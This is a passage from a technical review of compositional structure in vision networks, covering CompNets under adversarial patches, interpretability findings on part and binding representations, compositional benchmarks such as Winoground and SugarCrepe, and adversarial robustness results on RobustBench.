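Compositional convolutional networks, or CompNets, combine learned features with an explicit model of parts. The idea grew out of an attempt to find parts inside an ordinary network. In *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) ran pictures of vehicles through VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and grouped the activity in one of its later layers into clusters. Many clusters corresponded to recognisable parts, such as a wheel or a headlight. No single cluster was a very good detector, so they combined votes from several nearby clusters to detect each part. They then pasted other objects over 20% to 80% of each vehicle. Once a large share of the vehicle was hidden, voting found the parts better than deep networks trained to detect them, although neither method had been trained on partly hidden vehicles.

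CompNets extend this from parts to whole objects. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, describe how a CompNet scores a category. VGG-16 first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors $f_i$, one for each position $i$. For each category, the CompNet has several templates that state which clusters to expect at which position. It also has an occluder model, learned from pictures without any of the objects, that states what unrelated material looks like. The probability of the features under a template is

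$$p(F) = \prod_i p(f_i \mid \text{object})^{z_i}\; p(f_i \mid \text{occluder})^{1-z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the object is visible at position $i$ and 0 if something hides it. The CompNet sets each $z_i$ to whichever value explains the features better. In grammatical terms, the choice of a template is an Or-node and the template's list of parts is an And-node. The grammar has only one level, and it fixes the place of each part without describing relations between parts.

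Cosgrove and colleagues tested CompNets against adversarial patches, which are small areas of a picture that an attacker may change completely. A patch is easy to see but hard to defend against, because the attacker can choose its content and position. One of their attacks cut pieces from a library of misleading textures and learned where to put them. They compared CompNets with an ordinary VGG-16 and one trained on pictures with adversarial patches. The table gives the share of all pictures that each network still classified correctly, calculated from its accuracy and the attack's success rate. The patch covered up to 10% of each picture in PASCAL3D+, a set of object photographs, and up to 1% of each traffic-sign picture.

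| Network | Objects, clean | Objects, patched | Signs, clean | Signs, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.8% | 8.3% | 95.2% | 9.4% |
| VGG-16, trained on patches | 96.0% | 63.2% | 95.5% | 19.2% |
| CompNet | 98.2% | 90.5% | 61.7% | 47.1% |
| CompNet, features tuned for signs | – | – | 75.9% | 45.1% |
| The same, used only when VGG-16 is unsure | – | – | 93.0% | 33.1% |

This is the largest benefit that any of these designs achieved on object photographs. It has a natural explanation in the model, which can also mark where it detected an occluder. In one picture, the attack pasted extra wheels onto the scene, and the CompNet ignored them because they were in the wrong places. Nobody labelled the parts, so extra labels cannot explain the result, and all the networks started from the same VGG-16. However, the occluder model required additional pictures, and Cosgrove and colleagues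 did not report how a CompNet performs under attack without that model.

The CompNet misread more than a third of the clean traffic signs because speed limit signs differ only in their digits, and the clusters were too coarse to tell them apart. Tuning the features to the individual signs helped. Running an ordinary network first, and using the CompNet only when the first network's confidence fell below 95%, helped more. But this makes the defence easy to bypass, because an image never reaches the CompNet if its patch makes the first network confidently wrong. The attack succeeded on 64.4% of the signs that this combined system had classified correctly, compared with 23.7% for the CompNet alone.

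The attacks could have been stronger, since the attacker could query the network but not look inside it, and no attack specifically targeted the occluder model. An adaptive attacker would design a patch whose features match the wrong category's template at the patch's position, so that the CompNet would count the patch as evidence instead of ignoring it. The patch-trained rival was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on a weaker attack with random positions; training it on the stronger one would have taken too much computation. Success rates against the CompNet rose to 49.2% when the attacker split the same area into eight patches, and to 71.8% when a patch could cover half the picture.

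### Why the benefit need not carry over to faint changes

A patch changes a few positions completely, while a typical adversarial perturbation changes every position slightly. An example with invented numbers shows why a CompNet handles patches much better than such perturbations.

Suppose a picture of a car has 100 positions. At each one, a category gains up to 2 points if the features fit its template better than they fit the occluder model, and 0 otherwise. "Car" earns 2 points at 70 positions, for a total of 140, and "bus" earns 2 points at 30 positions, for a total of 60.

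A patch that controls 10 positions can remove at most 20 points from "car" and add at most 20 to "bus", so "car" still wins 120 to 80. The patch would have to control 20 positions even to force a tie. The limit on each position's contribution protects the network. A standard classifier has no such limit, so a single patch with extreme features can outweigh the rest of the picture.

Now suppose an attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. If the change lowers the score for "car" from 2 to 0.8 at each of its 70 positions, the total falls to 56, and "bus" wins with 60. The occluder model does not prevent this, because it can only discard evidence that has already become worthless, and here some useful evidence remains at every position. The limit per position does not help either, because the attacker does not need a large effect at any position.

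Whether such a change exists depends on how easily a faint perturbation moves the feature vectors. A CompNet takes these vectors from an ordinary VGG-16, so there is little reason to expect them to be stable. Cosgrove and colleagues tested only patches. Their results support the case for grammars when objects are partly hidden, because the visible parts remain reliable and the model has to work out which parts to trust. A faint perturbation can leave the model with no reliable parts.

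## What is found inside networks trained on natural images

The part detectors in a CompNet came from VGG-16, which had learned them from labels for whole objects. If ordinary training can also teach a network how parts fit together, nobody needs to build in a grammar. But ordinary networks are brittle, so finding a full decomposition inside one would be evidence against Goertzel's remedy, because the network would be brittle despite having a compositional representation.

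### How researchers look inside

A *probe* is a small decoder trained to predict some property, such as whether a patch shows a wheel, from a network's recorded activity on many pictures. A successful probe shows that the activity carries this information, but the network may not use it. Singal (2026) also warns in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that a flexible enough probe can fit structure that the features do not make readily available.

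*Feature visualization* starts from noise or a photograph and changes the pixels step by step to excite one neuron as much as possible. The search resembles the one that produced fooling images, except that it targets a neuron inside the network. The search adds features because they excite the neuron, though the neuron may respond to other things too.

*Circuit tracing* reads the weights that connect neurons in successive layers. It can show how a network computes a feature from simpler ones.

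In an *intervention*, researchers alter part of the network's internal state and check whether the output changes as predicted. This is the most direct test of whether the network uses what they found, although a large alteration can put the network into a state that no picture would produce.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used several methods to study neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Feature visualization produced images of curves, and the photographs that excited these neurons most also contained curves. When the researchers rotated a picture, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They also set the weights of an artificial detector by hand, using the method they had found in the network, and it behaved much like the original; *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and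 colleagues, 2021) describes this reconstruction. Some of these tests take far more effort for a complicated feature such as a dog's head, so the evidence is generally weaker for object parts than for curves.

### A learned rule for cars

One neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. Like other neurons in a convolutional network, it computes a weighted sum at each position $p$:

$$a_{\text{car}}(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_k \sum_{\delta} w_k(\delta)\, a_k(p+\delta)\Big)$$

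Here $a_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the previous layer, $\delta$ runs over the positions in a small square around $p$, and $b$ is a constant. Olah and colleagues found that the neuron responds to car windows at the top of the square and wheels at the bottom. Written as a production rule, this would be "a car consists of windows above wheels". Nobody gave the network this rule. This pattern is probably the closest thing to a production rule that anyone has found in a network trained on photographs.

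The resemblance is imperfect because an And-node requires every part, whereas the neuron adds up evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that windows and wheels in the right places each have a weight of 1, and that $b = -1$. A car that excites both features to 0.8 gives the neuron an activity of 0.6. Wheels alone that excite their feature to 1.8 give it an activity of 0.8, so a striking set of wheels can excite the neuron more than a whole car. Later layers could correct this, but this effect may help explain why extra copies of a feature in fooling images raised a network's confidence.

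InceptionV1 also contains something like an Or-node. One group of its neurons assembles left-facing dog heads, another assembles right-facing ones, and each group inhibits the other. A later neuron responds to both orientations. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had not produced a cruder neuron that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They had not yet tested their account of this circuit by editing the weights.

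InceptionV1 is better known as GoogLeNet. DeepFool fooled this architecture with changes averaging about 0.2% of the length of the image vector, so a network can learn rules about parts and still be extremely brittle. This is evidence against the remedy but doesn't refute it, because a few circuits are not a full decomposition of the network, and a defender can reply that the label also depends on many connections that nobody has traced.

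Readable features can help an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes maps of the features that groups of neurons represent together. One map showed that a network distinguished frying pans from woks by sensible differences in shape, but also by treating noodles as evidence for a wok. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled the network 45% of the time. Some other attacks that people designed by studying the features succeeded 93% of the time. A grammar could require the noodles to be in the pan, but it might still count them as evidence for a wok if it learned from the same photographs.

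### Neurons with several meanings

In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly seem to detect dogs, and no neuron detects only cars. Olah and colleagues explain this as superposition. A later layer can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. Recovering it would be harder in an image of a dog looking out of a car window.

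Mixed neurons, which respond to several different things, make it difficult to read a parse from a network's activity. The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, now thinks researchers misread this example. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that 4e:55 detects V shapes, which appear in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, bullet-train noses and pool-table corners also excite it, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata later revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with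 the V as their common feature.

Cammarata's general explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and then adds related ones. In a language model, for example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Superposition would instead put unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they seldom occur at the same time.

Much of the argument relies on counts of interpretable neurons in language models. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 now seem to have one main meaning. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, the estimate is roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that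 the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still look mixed to Nanda, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. One possible test is whether a neuron ever contributes two unrelated concepts at once, but a neuron with several meanings could still pass if those meanings never occurred together.

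The audits of language models reveal little about vision, so the InceptionV1 examples matter more here. Cammarata also reports more than a hundred neurons in that network that each detect a pose across different kinds of objects, such as cars and dogs. If this is right, the network represents pose partly separately from the object, and it reuses simple shapes across objects much as a grammar uses the same wheel for cars and trucks. InceptionV1 would then be more compositional than *Zoom In* suggested, though it would be just as easy to fool. Superposition would also be a less likely cause of its brittleness.

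### Which patches belong to the same object

A car neuron can fire without anything in the network recording which wheels belong to which car. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for such a record in vision transformers. These networks cut a picture into a grid of small patches and keep a vector for each patch, which they update in every layer. The researchers trained a probe to decide from two patches' vectors, $x$ and $y$, whether the patches showed the same object:

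$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ select the small part of each vector that is compared, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. The pictures came from ADE20K, a collection of scenes where people have outlined every object.

| Network | What training rewarded | Best probe accuracy | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | Consistent descriptions of altered views of a picture | 90.2% | 78% |
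| Supervised transformer | Naming the main object | 84.2% | 39% |
| CLIP | Matching pictures with captions | 82.9% | 65% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 13% |
| Always answering "different" | – | 72.6% | – |

Goertzel is interested in training methods that minimise reconstruction error. MAE is trained to reconstruct missing patches, and it encoded which patches belong together much less well than the other models. This is only indirect evidence against difference target propagation, which works differently.

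A simpler probe that gave each patch a score and added the two scores did much worse. A sum of separate scores cannot express "same" in any network, though Li and colleagues took this result as a sign that the network stores the relation in a form suited to pairwise comparison. To see why the sum fails, suppose patches from object A score $u_A$, patches from object B score $u_B$, and the probe outputs "same" above a threshold $t$. Getting both matching pairs right requires $2u_A > t$ and $2u_B > t$. Together these imply $u_A + u_B > t$, so the probe also outputs "same" for a patch from A and a patch from B.

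The pairwise probe beat a probe that first guessed each patch's category and then compared the guesses, so the network must represent more than whether two patches share a category. In a test picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 increasingly separated the individual objects, while later layers grouped all the cars together.

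Singal found that the grouping also weakens with distance. For two patches of the same object, $d$ patches apart, the probability that a probe answered "same" followed

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

On a second collection of photographs, the newer model DINOv3 had $\lambda \approx 5.5$ and $c \approx 0.43$, so the first term shrinks by almost two thirds every five or six patches and the probability levels off at about 0.43. Accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5% for the smallest objects and 61.6% for the largest. Singal acknowledges that some decline is unsurprising, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. But a grammar has to connect the front and back wheels of a bus however much of the picture the bus fills.

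The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same category, such as two chairs, than at separating objects of different categories, such as a chair and a table. This gap was about twice what similarity between the vectors alone would produce. Occlusion made no difference once Singal had allowed for object size.

Singal's probe grouped a part with its whole, such as a handle with its mug, as readily as it grouped two patches of the whole. A parse tree would keep the handle as a separate node below the mug. However, the probe's training labels marked only whole objects, so it wasn't trained to separate a handle from its mug. A probe trained on labeled parts might detect that boundary.

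Li and colleagues tested whether the network needs this information by altering it. They isolated the component of each patch's vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of the same picture. When a system used the altered vectors to outline individual objects, its score for overlap with the true outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead gave every patch the average component for its object, the score rose from 35.1% to 37.0%. The second result is more convincing, because shuffling almost any part of the vectors might lower the score.

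Both interventions concern outlining objects, but a classifier only has to name them. In the transformer trained on labels, the same-object information was most readable 39% of the way through the network, well before the final answer. The network may group patches correctly but not use the grouping to choose its label, and then the grouping would do little to prevent labeling errors.

### Finding an object by its position

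Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how attributes stay attached to objects in Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model. They showed it a grid of coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the remaining one. Its internal state first represented that object's position, most clearly in layers 19 and 20. The object's colour and shape became readable only in layers 23 to 27. The model therefore seems to find the object's position first and then use it to retrieve the colour and shape.

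A transformer decides which patches to read by comparing a query with a vector for each patch, called a key. Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions, A and B, over many pictures:

$$D_{A \to B} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,k_B - k_A\,]$$

Because different shapes appeared at each position, averaging should leave mainly the difference in location. The researchers added $D_{A \to B}$ to the keys of the object at A, subtracted it from the keys of the object at B, and asked for the colour of the shape at A. If the model looks objects up by position, it should name the other object's colour. It did so 93% to 99% of the time when they altered layers 21 to 28, and far less often when they altered only earlier layers.

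The same mechanism explains some of the model's mistakes. When many objects shared colours and shapes, its representation of position was weaker and it made more errors. Replacing the weak representation with an average one from easier pictures recovered about half of the lost accuracy:

| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects that share attributes | Shared attributes, position replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
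| 3 by 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 by 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

This is strong causal evidence that a trained network binds attributes to objects through a mechanism nobody designed. However, the evidence comes from one model and from tidy grids of separate shapes. Binding by position is also not enough for a grammar, because it can link "red" to the square at the top left but does not by itself record that two shapes are parts of a larger one.

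### Sums of attributes in CLIP

CLIP gives each picture and each caption a single vector. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) investigates whether these vectors have a linear factorization. One way to find the components is by averaging. With $m$ as the average over all combinations of colour and shape,

$$u_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} z(\text{red}, s) - m, \qquad z(\text{red, circle}) \approx m + u_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{circle}}$$

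where $s$ runs over the $n$ shapes and $v_{\text{circle}}$ is the corresponding average over colours. The vector $u_{\text{red}}$ works as an "ideal word" for red, which need not match the vector that CLIP gives to the actual word. Such sums approximated CLIP's own vectors well enough to be useful for classifying and retrieving pictures.

This agrees with the tests by Uselis and colleagues, who found CLIP's features partly additive. Additive vectors for captions are weaker evidence about vision than additive vectors for pictures, because a caption is already divided into words. Representing a whole picture as one sum also leaves the binding problem unsolved. Qwen2-VL-7B can keep objects apart because it has separate vectors for different places in the picture.

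### High accuracy without arrangement

A network can also name objects well while ignoring how their parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier called BagNet that cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. It examines each small patch separately, gives every category a score for that patch, and averages the scores over all $N$ patches:

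$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} g_c(x_p)$$

BagNet averages its results over small image patches, so rearranging the patches of a face, with each patch intact, would not change its answer. With patches of only 17 by 17 pixels, BagNet was about as accurate on ImageNet as AlexNet.

BagNet shows that a network can reach AlexNet's level of accuracy on ImageNet without learning a visual grammar. Feathers in one patch and a beak in another may be enough to identify a bird. Brendel and Bethge also found that standard networks such as VGG-16 made errors similar to BagNet's and relied on similar parts of the image.

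Ordinary training can also teach a network how parts are arranged, since the car neuron in InceptionV1 uses the arrangement of windows and wheels. But the network may not depend on that arrangement to classify an image. If scattered textures already identify the car, the network can reach the right label without the car neuron, and an attacker can change the label by changing the textures.

### What adversarial training changes

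Networks that resist attack offer a test of Goertzel's Proposition 2. If robustness requires a readable decomposition, robust networks should have one. Most of the robust networks that researchers have studied come from adversarial training, which replaces the usual goal of a low average error with

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

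where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L_\theta$ for its error on a picture $x$ with label $y$. For each batch of training pictures, an attack first searches for the change $\delta$ that increases the error most, usually in several small steps along the gradient. The network then adjusts its weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures. The attack starts afresh on the next batch, so the network always trains against its current weaknesses.

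A linear classifier shows which features survive this. If an attacker can change each input by at most $\epsilon$, the worst-case score for the correct label is

$$\min_{\delta}\; y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = \sum_i \big(y\,w_i x_i - \epsilon|w_i|\big)$$

Suppose one input is a strong cue of size 1 that agrees with the label 95% of the time, and another is a faint cue of size 0.01 that always agrees. Ordinary training eventually gives the faint cue a very large weight, because relying on it removes every error. But with $\epsilon = 0.03$, each unit of weight on the faint cue contributes $0.01 - 0.03 = -0.02$ to the worst-case score, so adversarial training drives that weight to zero and relies on the strong cue. It selects cues by strength, regardless of whether they represent parts, so a high-contrast template of a whole face could survive as easily as a set of detectors for eyes, nose and mouth.

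Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. They looked at the representation $R(x)$, which is the activity of the second-to-last layer. Starting from one picture, $x_1$, they searched for a change that would give it the representation of an unrelated picture, $x_2$:

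$$\min_{\delta}\; \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

In the ordinary network, the search succeeded while the altered picture still looked like $x_1$. Two pictures that looked nothing alike could therefore have almost the same representation. In the robust network, the altered picture came to resemble $x_2$, even for categories absent from the training set.

Part of this result follows from robustness itself. If changing an image by length $r$ can move its representation by at most $Kr$, then making $x_1$ match $R(x_2)$ takes a change of length at least $\|R(x_1)-R(x_2)\|/K$, and robust training tends to make $K$ small. But Engstrom and colleagues found that the benefit extended far beyond the size of change used in training, and that it also appeared in feature visualization. When they changed a picture to maximise a single number in the robust representation, recognisable features emerged,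 and maximising the same number produced the same kind of feature from different starting pictures. With the ordinary network, this mostly produced patterns that meant nothing to people.

These features are more human-like, which supports Goertzel's broader conjecture that robust networks recognise features people recognise, but they are not yet evidence that the networks decompose objects into parts. ResNet-50 averages each feature over the whole picture before this layer, so a value can indicate that eyes are present but does not directly encode where they are or which face they belong to. Being able to recover a picture from its representation does not establish a decomposition into parts either, because a representation can preserve the look of a face without representing the nose as a separate part.

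Existing methods could provide a better test. Researchers could train ordinary and robust transformers on the same pictures, match them for accuracy on clean images, and test both with Li and colleagues' same-object probe and a second probe trained on labelled parts. If Proposition 2 is right, both probes will do better on the robust transformers. If the probes did equally well on both kinds, adversarial training would have produced robustness without making the decomposition any more readable.

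## Tests of current vision and vision-language models

Outsiders cannot probe the internal states of commercial models such as GPT-5, but they can test how the models behave. Tests of compositional skill require a model to match captions to images or generate images from prompts, while tests of robustness use perturbed images. Researchers rarely seem to run both kinds of test on the same models, so we have to infer any link between the two abilities from separate results.

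### Captions that differ only in word order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 test items, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The model must match each caption to its photograph. In one item, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

The model rates how well each caption fits each photograph, which gives four scores. To pass an item, it must score both correct pairs higher than both incorrect pairs. CLIP passed 8.0% of the items, compared with 85.5% for people recruited online. Random scoring would pass 16.7%, because only one of the six ways to choose the two highest scores is right.

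Every model in the 2022 study scored below chance. A model that ignored word order completely would also score below chance, because it would give both captions the same score for a photograph and pass no items. CLIP did much better when the swap changed the meaning of the words themselves. In a group of 26 items that includes "watching the present" and "presenting the watch", it chose the right caption for both photographs 80.8% of the time, about as often as people did.

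*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a larger test called ARO, with more than 50,000 items on attributes, relations and word order. A typical item shows a horse eating grass, and the model chooses between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The model BLIP gave the wrong caption a probability of 81%. CLIP chose correctly for 56% of spatial relations and 61% of verbs, where guessing would give 50%. CLIP scored 62% on binding attributes to the right objects, with captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". BLIP scored 88% on these, so not every model had trouble with binding.

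Yuksekgonul and colleagues blame the training task. CLIP learns by matching a picture to its caption in a batch of otherwise unrelated captions. If only one caption mentions a horse and grass, CLIP can find it from those words without using their order. To test this, they shuffled the words in every caption, and in a separate test they cut every picture into nine pieces and rearranged them. Most models became only slightly worse at finding the matching caption or picture. Work on BagNet had already shown that a classifier can name objects without knowing how their parts are arranged, and the same shortcut evidently works for matching captions.

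If the training task is the problem, a harder task should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues added very similar pictures and captions with rearranged words to each batch, so that a model could no longer match pictures to captions from the set of words alone. This clearly improved CLIP's scores on ARO, but researchers soon found that a model could improve on ARO without making better use of the pictures.

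### Scores that were too high and scores that were too low

A program can reject the caption "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture, because grass does not eat horses. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tried two text-only programs on ARO and similar tests. One rated how plausible a caption was and the other checked its grammar. On nine out of ten tasks, at least one of them did better than the best CLIP models. Training on captions with rearranged words may therefore have taught models mainly to recognise odd sentences.

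The SugarCrepe test removes this clue. ChatGPT wrote fluent, plausible wrong captions, and people discarded those that fit the picture. The researchers then dropped items until the text-only programs scored the wrong caption higher about as often as the right one. In one item, the right caption describes a woman behind a fence looking at an elephant, and the wrong one describes an elephant behind a fence looking at a woman. On SugarCrepe, the special training improved models much less than earlier tests had suggested.

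Only 912 of SugarCrepe's 7,512 wrong captions swap two objects or two attributes. The rest replace something in the caption or add something to it, and a model can often catch these by checking whether the picture contains the thing mentioned. A model could therefore get a high overall score with little ability to bind attributes to objects, so the swap results are a better measure of this ability than the average. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out another problem, which is that SugarCrepe's pictures and captions come from COCO, a collection that some researchers also use for training. The paper prefers SugarCrepe++, a later version that adds a second correct caption in different words so that a model can't rely on wording alone.

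Winoground has the opposite fault, because some of its items are hard for reasons unrelated to composition. According to an analysis cited in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual or barely grammatical captions. One caption, "it starts with Z and ends with A", describes a zebra. People passed only 41.2% of the items that depend on this kind of non-literal reading.

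The scoring rule can also hide ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model rates the correct pairs 0.9 and 0.5 and the incorrect pairs 0.6 and 0.3. It fails the item because 0.5 is lower than 0.6. But the model may simply give one photograph high scores whatever the caption. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose comparing the two possible ways of pairing photographs with captions:

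$$s_{11} + s_{22} > s_{12} + s_{21}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score for photograph $i$ with caption $j$. A general bias toward one photograph adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. In the example, the correct pairing scores 1.4 and the incorrect pairing 0.9.

| | Passes under the original rule | Passes under the pairing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 16.7% | 50% |
| CLIP | 7.3% | 60.0% |
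| SigLIP, a similar model | 10.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% |
| People | 85.5% | Not measured |

CLIP scores far higher under the new rule, but the rule also makes the test easier, and 60% is only ten points above guessing. GPT-4.1's improvement is more convincing. Zhu and colleagues describe it as the first result to surpass people on Winoground, but the comparison isn't fair because the people were scored under the stricter rule and saw one photograph and one caption at a time. Thrush and colleagues expected people to do substantially better if they could see both photographs and both captions together.

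Zhu and colleagues also let models train on the test itself, without the answers. The model picks the pairings it is most confident about, trains on them as if they were correct, then repeats this with a lower confidence threshold. This raised SigLIP's score on Winoground from 67.0% to 72.5%, and it raised some scores on WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations, by up to 85.7% in relative terms. These models therefore contain information that the usual scores don't measure. But the procedure doesn't help someone who shows a model a single photograph, so the original scoring rule is closer to ordinary use.

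A further experiment shows how much the pairing rule depends on knowing which captions belong together. When SigLIP had to match all the photographs in Winoground to all the captions at once, it got 44.4% right. A model that recognised the words but ignored their order could narrow the choice for each photograph to two captions and guess between them, scoring about 50%. On ColorSwap, where the captions exchange colours between objects, SigLIP got 88.0% right, well above what such guessing would give. SigLIP seems to bind colours to objects fairly well, but there is much less evidence that it can handle the more varied sentences in Winoground.

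### Binding, counting and spatial relations in frontier models

Large multimodal models have now mostly solved the problem of binding a colour to an object in a simple picture. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 91.1% on ColorSwap under the strict rule. This comparison is hard to extend to newer models because Zhu and colleagues calculated the scores from the probabilities of the model's answers, which GPT-5 did not provide when they ran their tests.

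Results on spatial relations are more uneven. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (2026) compares small open models on several tests. Qwen2.5-VL did best on simple relations, scoring 89.1% at judging whether a statement such as "the cat is under the table" fits a picture, while the older LLaVA-1.5 scored 55.8%, close to guessing. Yet Qwen2.5-VL scored only 45.6% on questions about places seen from above, so a model can judge simple relations well and still do poorly on questions about a layout.

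Larger models have a similar gap. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 50.0% on a task that requires imagining objects in space, compared with about 79% for people. The best model in an earlier study scored 36.3%, so models are improving. However, the task requires much more than recognising how parts fit together, so a model could parse a picture correctly and still fail.

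Counting remains a weakness. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models' combined accuracy fell from 31.5% for scenes with four to eight objects to 1.0% for scenes with 26 or more. People scored 82.1% across all scenes, though they also did worse as the number of objects grew. The combined figures include weaker open models, so they understate what the best models can do. On questions about visible objects only, the models' scores ranged from 20.3% to 52.6%, and Claude scored highest.

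*From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) found that every model it tested struggled to count only those objects that met a given condition, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best overall on the paper's tests of spatial and functional understanding. Conditional counting requires a model to find each object, bind the right attributes to it, and keep track of which objects it has already counted. A parse graph with one node per object would make the last step trivial. But a model could represent every object separately and still make errors when counting from those representations, so the failure doesn't prove that these models lack such a structure.

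### Drawing what a prompt describes

Image generators can also assign attributes to the wrong objects, for example by producing a black dog and a brown cat from a prompt for a brown dog and a black cat. GenEval, a popular test of this, uses 553 prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions, and scores the images with an object detector and CLIP.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that these automatic judges had become unreliable as the pictures improved. It compared automatic scores with human judgements of pictures from eight generators. The two scores were close for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022 (44.8% automatic, 42.5% human), but far apart for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (75.4% automatic, 93.1% human). In a similar check on a newer method, *EPIC* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 pictures that the old test had marked as failures. GenEval scores therefore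 missed much of the progress in composition.

Some of the remaining errors came from misinterpreting the prompt rather than from generating the image. When a language model first expanded each prompt into a more detailed description, the image generator Flux.1-dev's human-rated score rose from 73.1% to 95.3%. Gemini's score reached 96.7%, which leaves little room for improvement on this test.

Kamath and colleagues therefore wrote 800 harder prompts with three to ten elements, where an element is an object, attribute, relation or number. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. Many combinations are deliberately odd, such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. The best generators got 85.3% of the elements right, but the highest accuracy on whole prompts was only 35.8%. The generators had the most trouble with counting, spatial relations and verbs.

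The low score for whole prompts does not necessarily mean that combining elements causes extra errors. If a generator gets each of $n$ elements right with probability 0.853, independently of the others, it gets them all right with probability

$$0.853^n$$

The predicted success rate is 62% for prompts with three elements and 20% for those with ten. Averaged over the eight prompt lengths, it is 38%, close to the actual 35.8%. Most failures are therefore what we would expect from many small chances of error, as in the earlier experiments on diffusion models. Binding errors still matter, because a colour on the wrong object counts as a wrong element.

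The 35.8% figure is also a year old, so it doesn't cover two newer OpenAI generators listed in *GenOlympiad* (2026), GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-2.5, which Kamath and colleagues could not have tested. *SANEval* (February 2026) still described binding attributes to several objects as a problem for image generators.

### Robust accuracy on standard benchmarks

Progress against adversarial perturbations has been slower. RobustBench tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, where the attacks may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The figures for 2024 come from Bunzel.

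| Network | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Most robust model, late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Most robust model, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

An ordinary network that classifies nearly 95% of clean pictures correctly gets none right under attack, so high accuracy alone does not bring any robustness. The 2024 model still fails on a quarter of the pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the most robust model scored 75.13% on clean pictures and 44.78% under attack.

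As of July 2026, these were still the best results on RobustBench, though better models may exist outside the leaderboard. The scores could also be somewhat too high, because AutoAttack uses the same attacks on every network instead of adapting them to each defence. It still exposes weak defences. In late 2020, three published methods on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scored below 0.3%.

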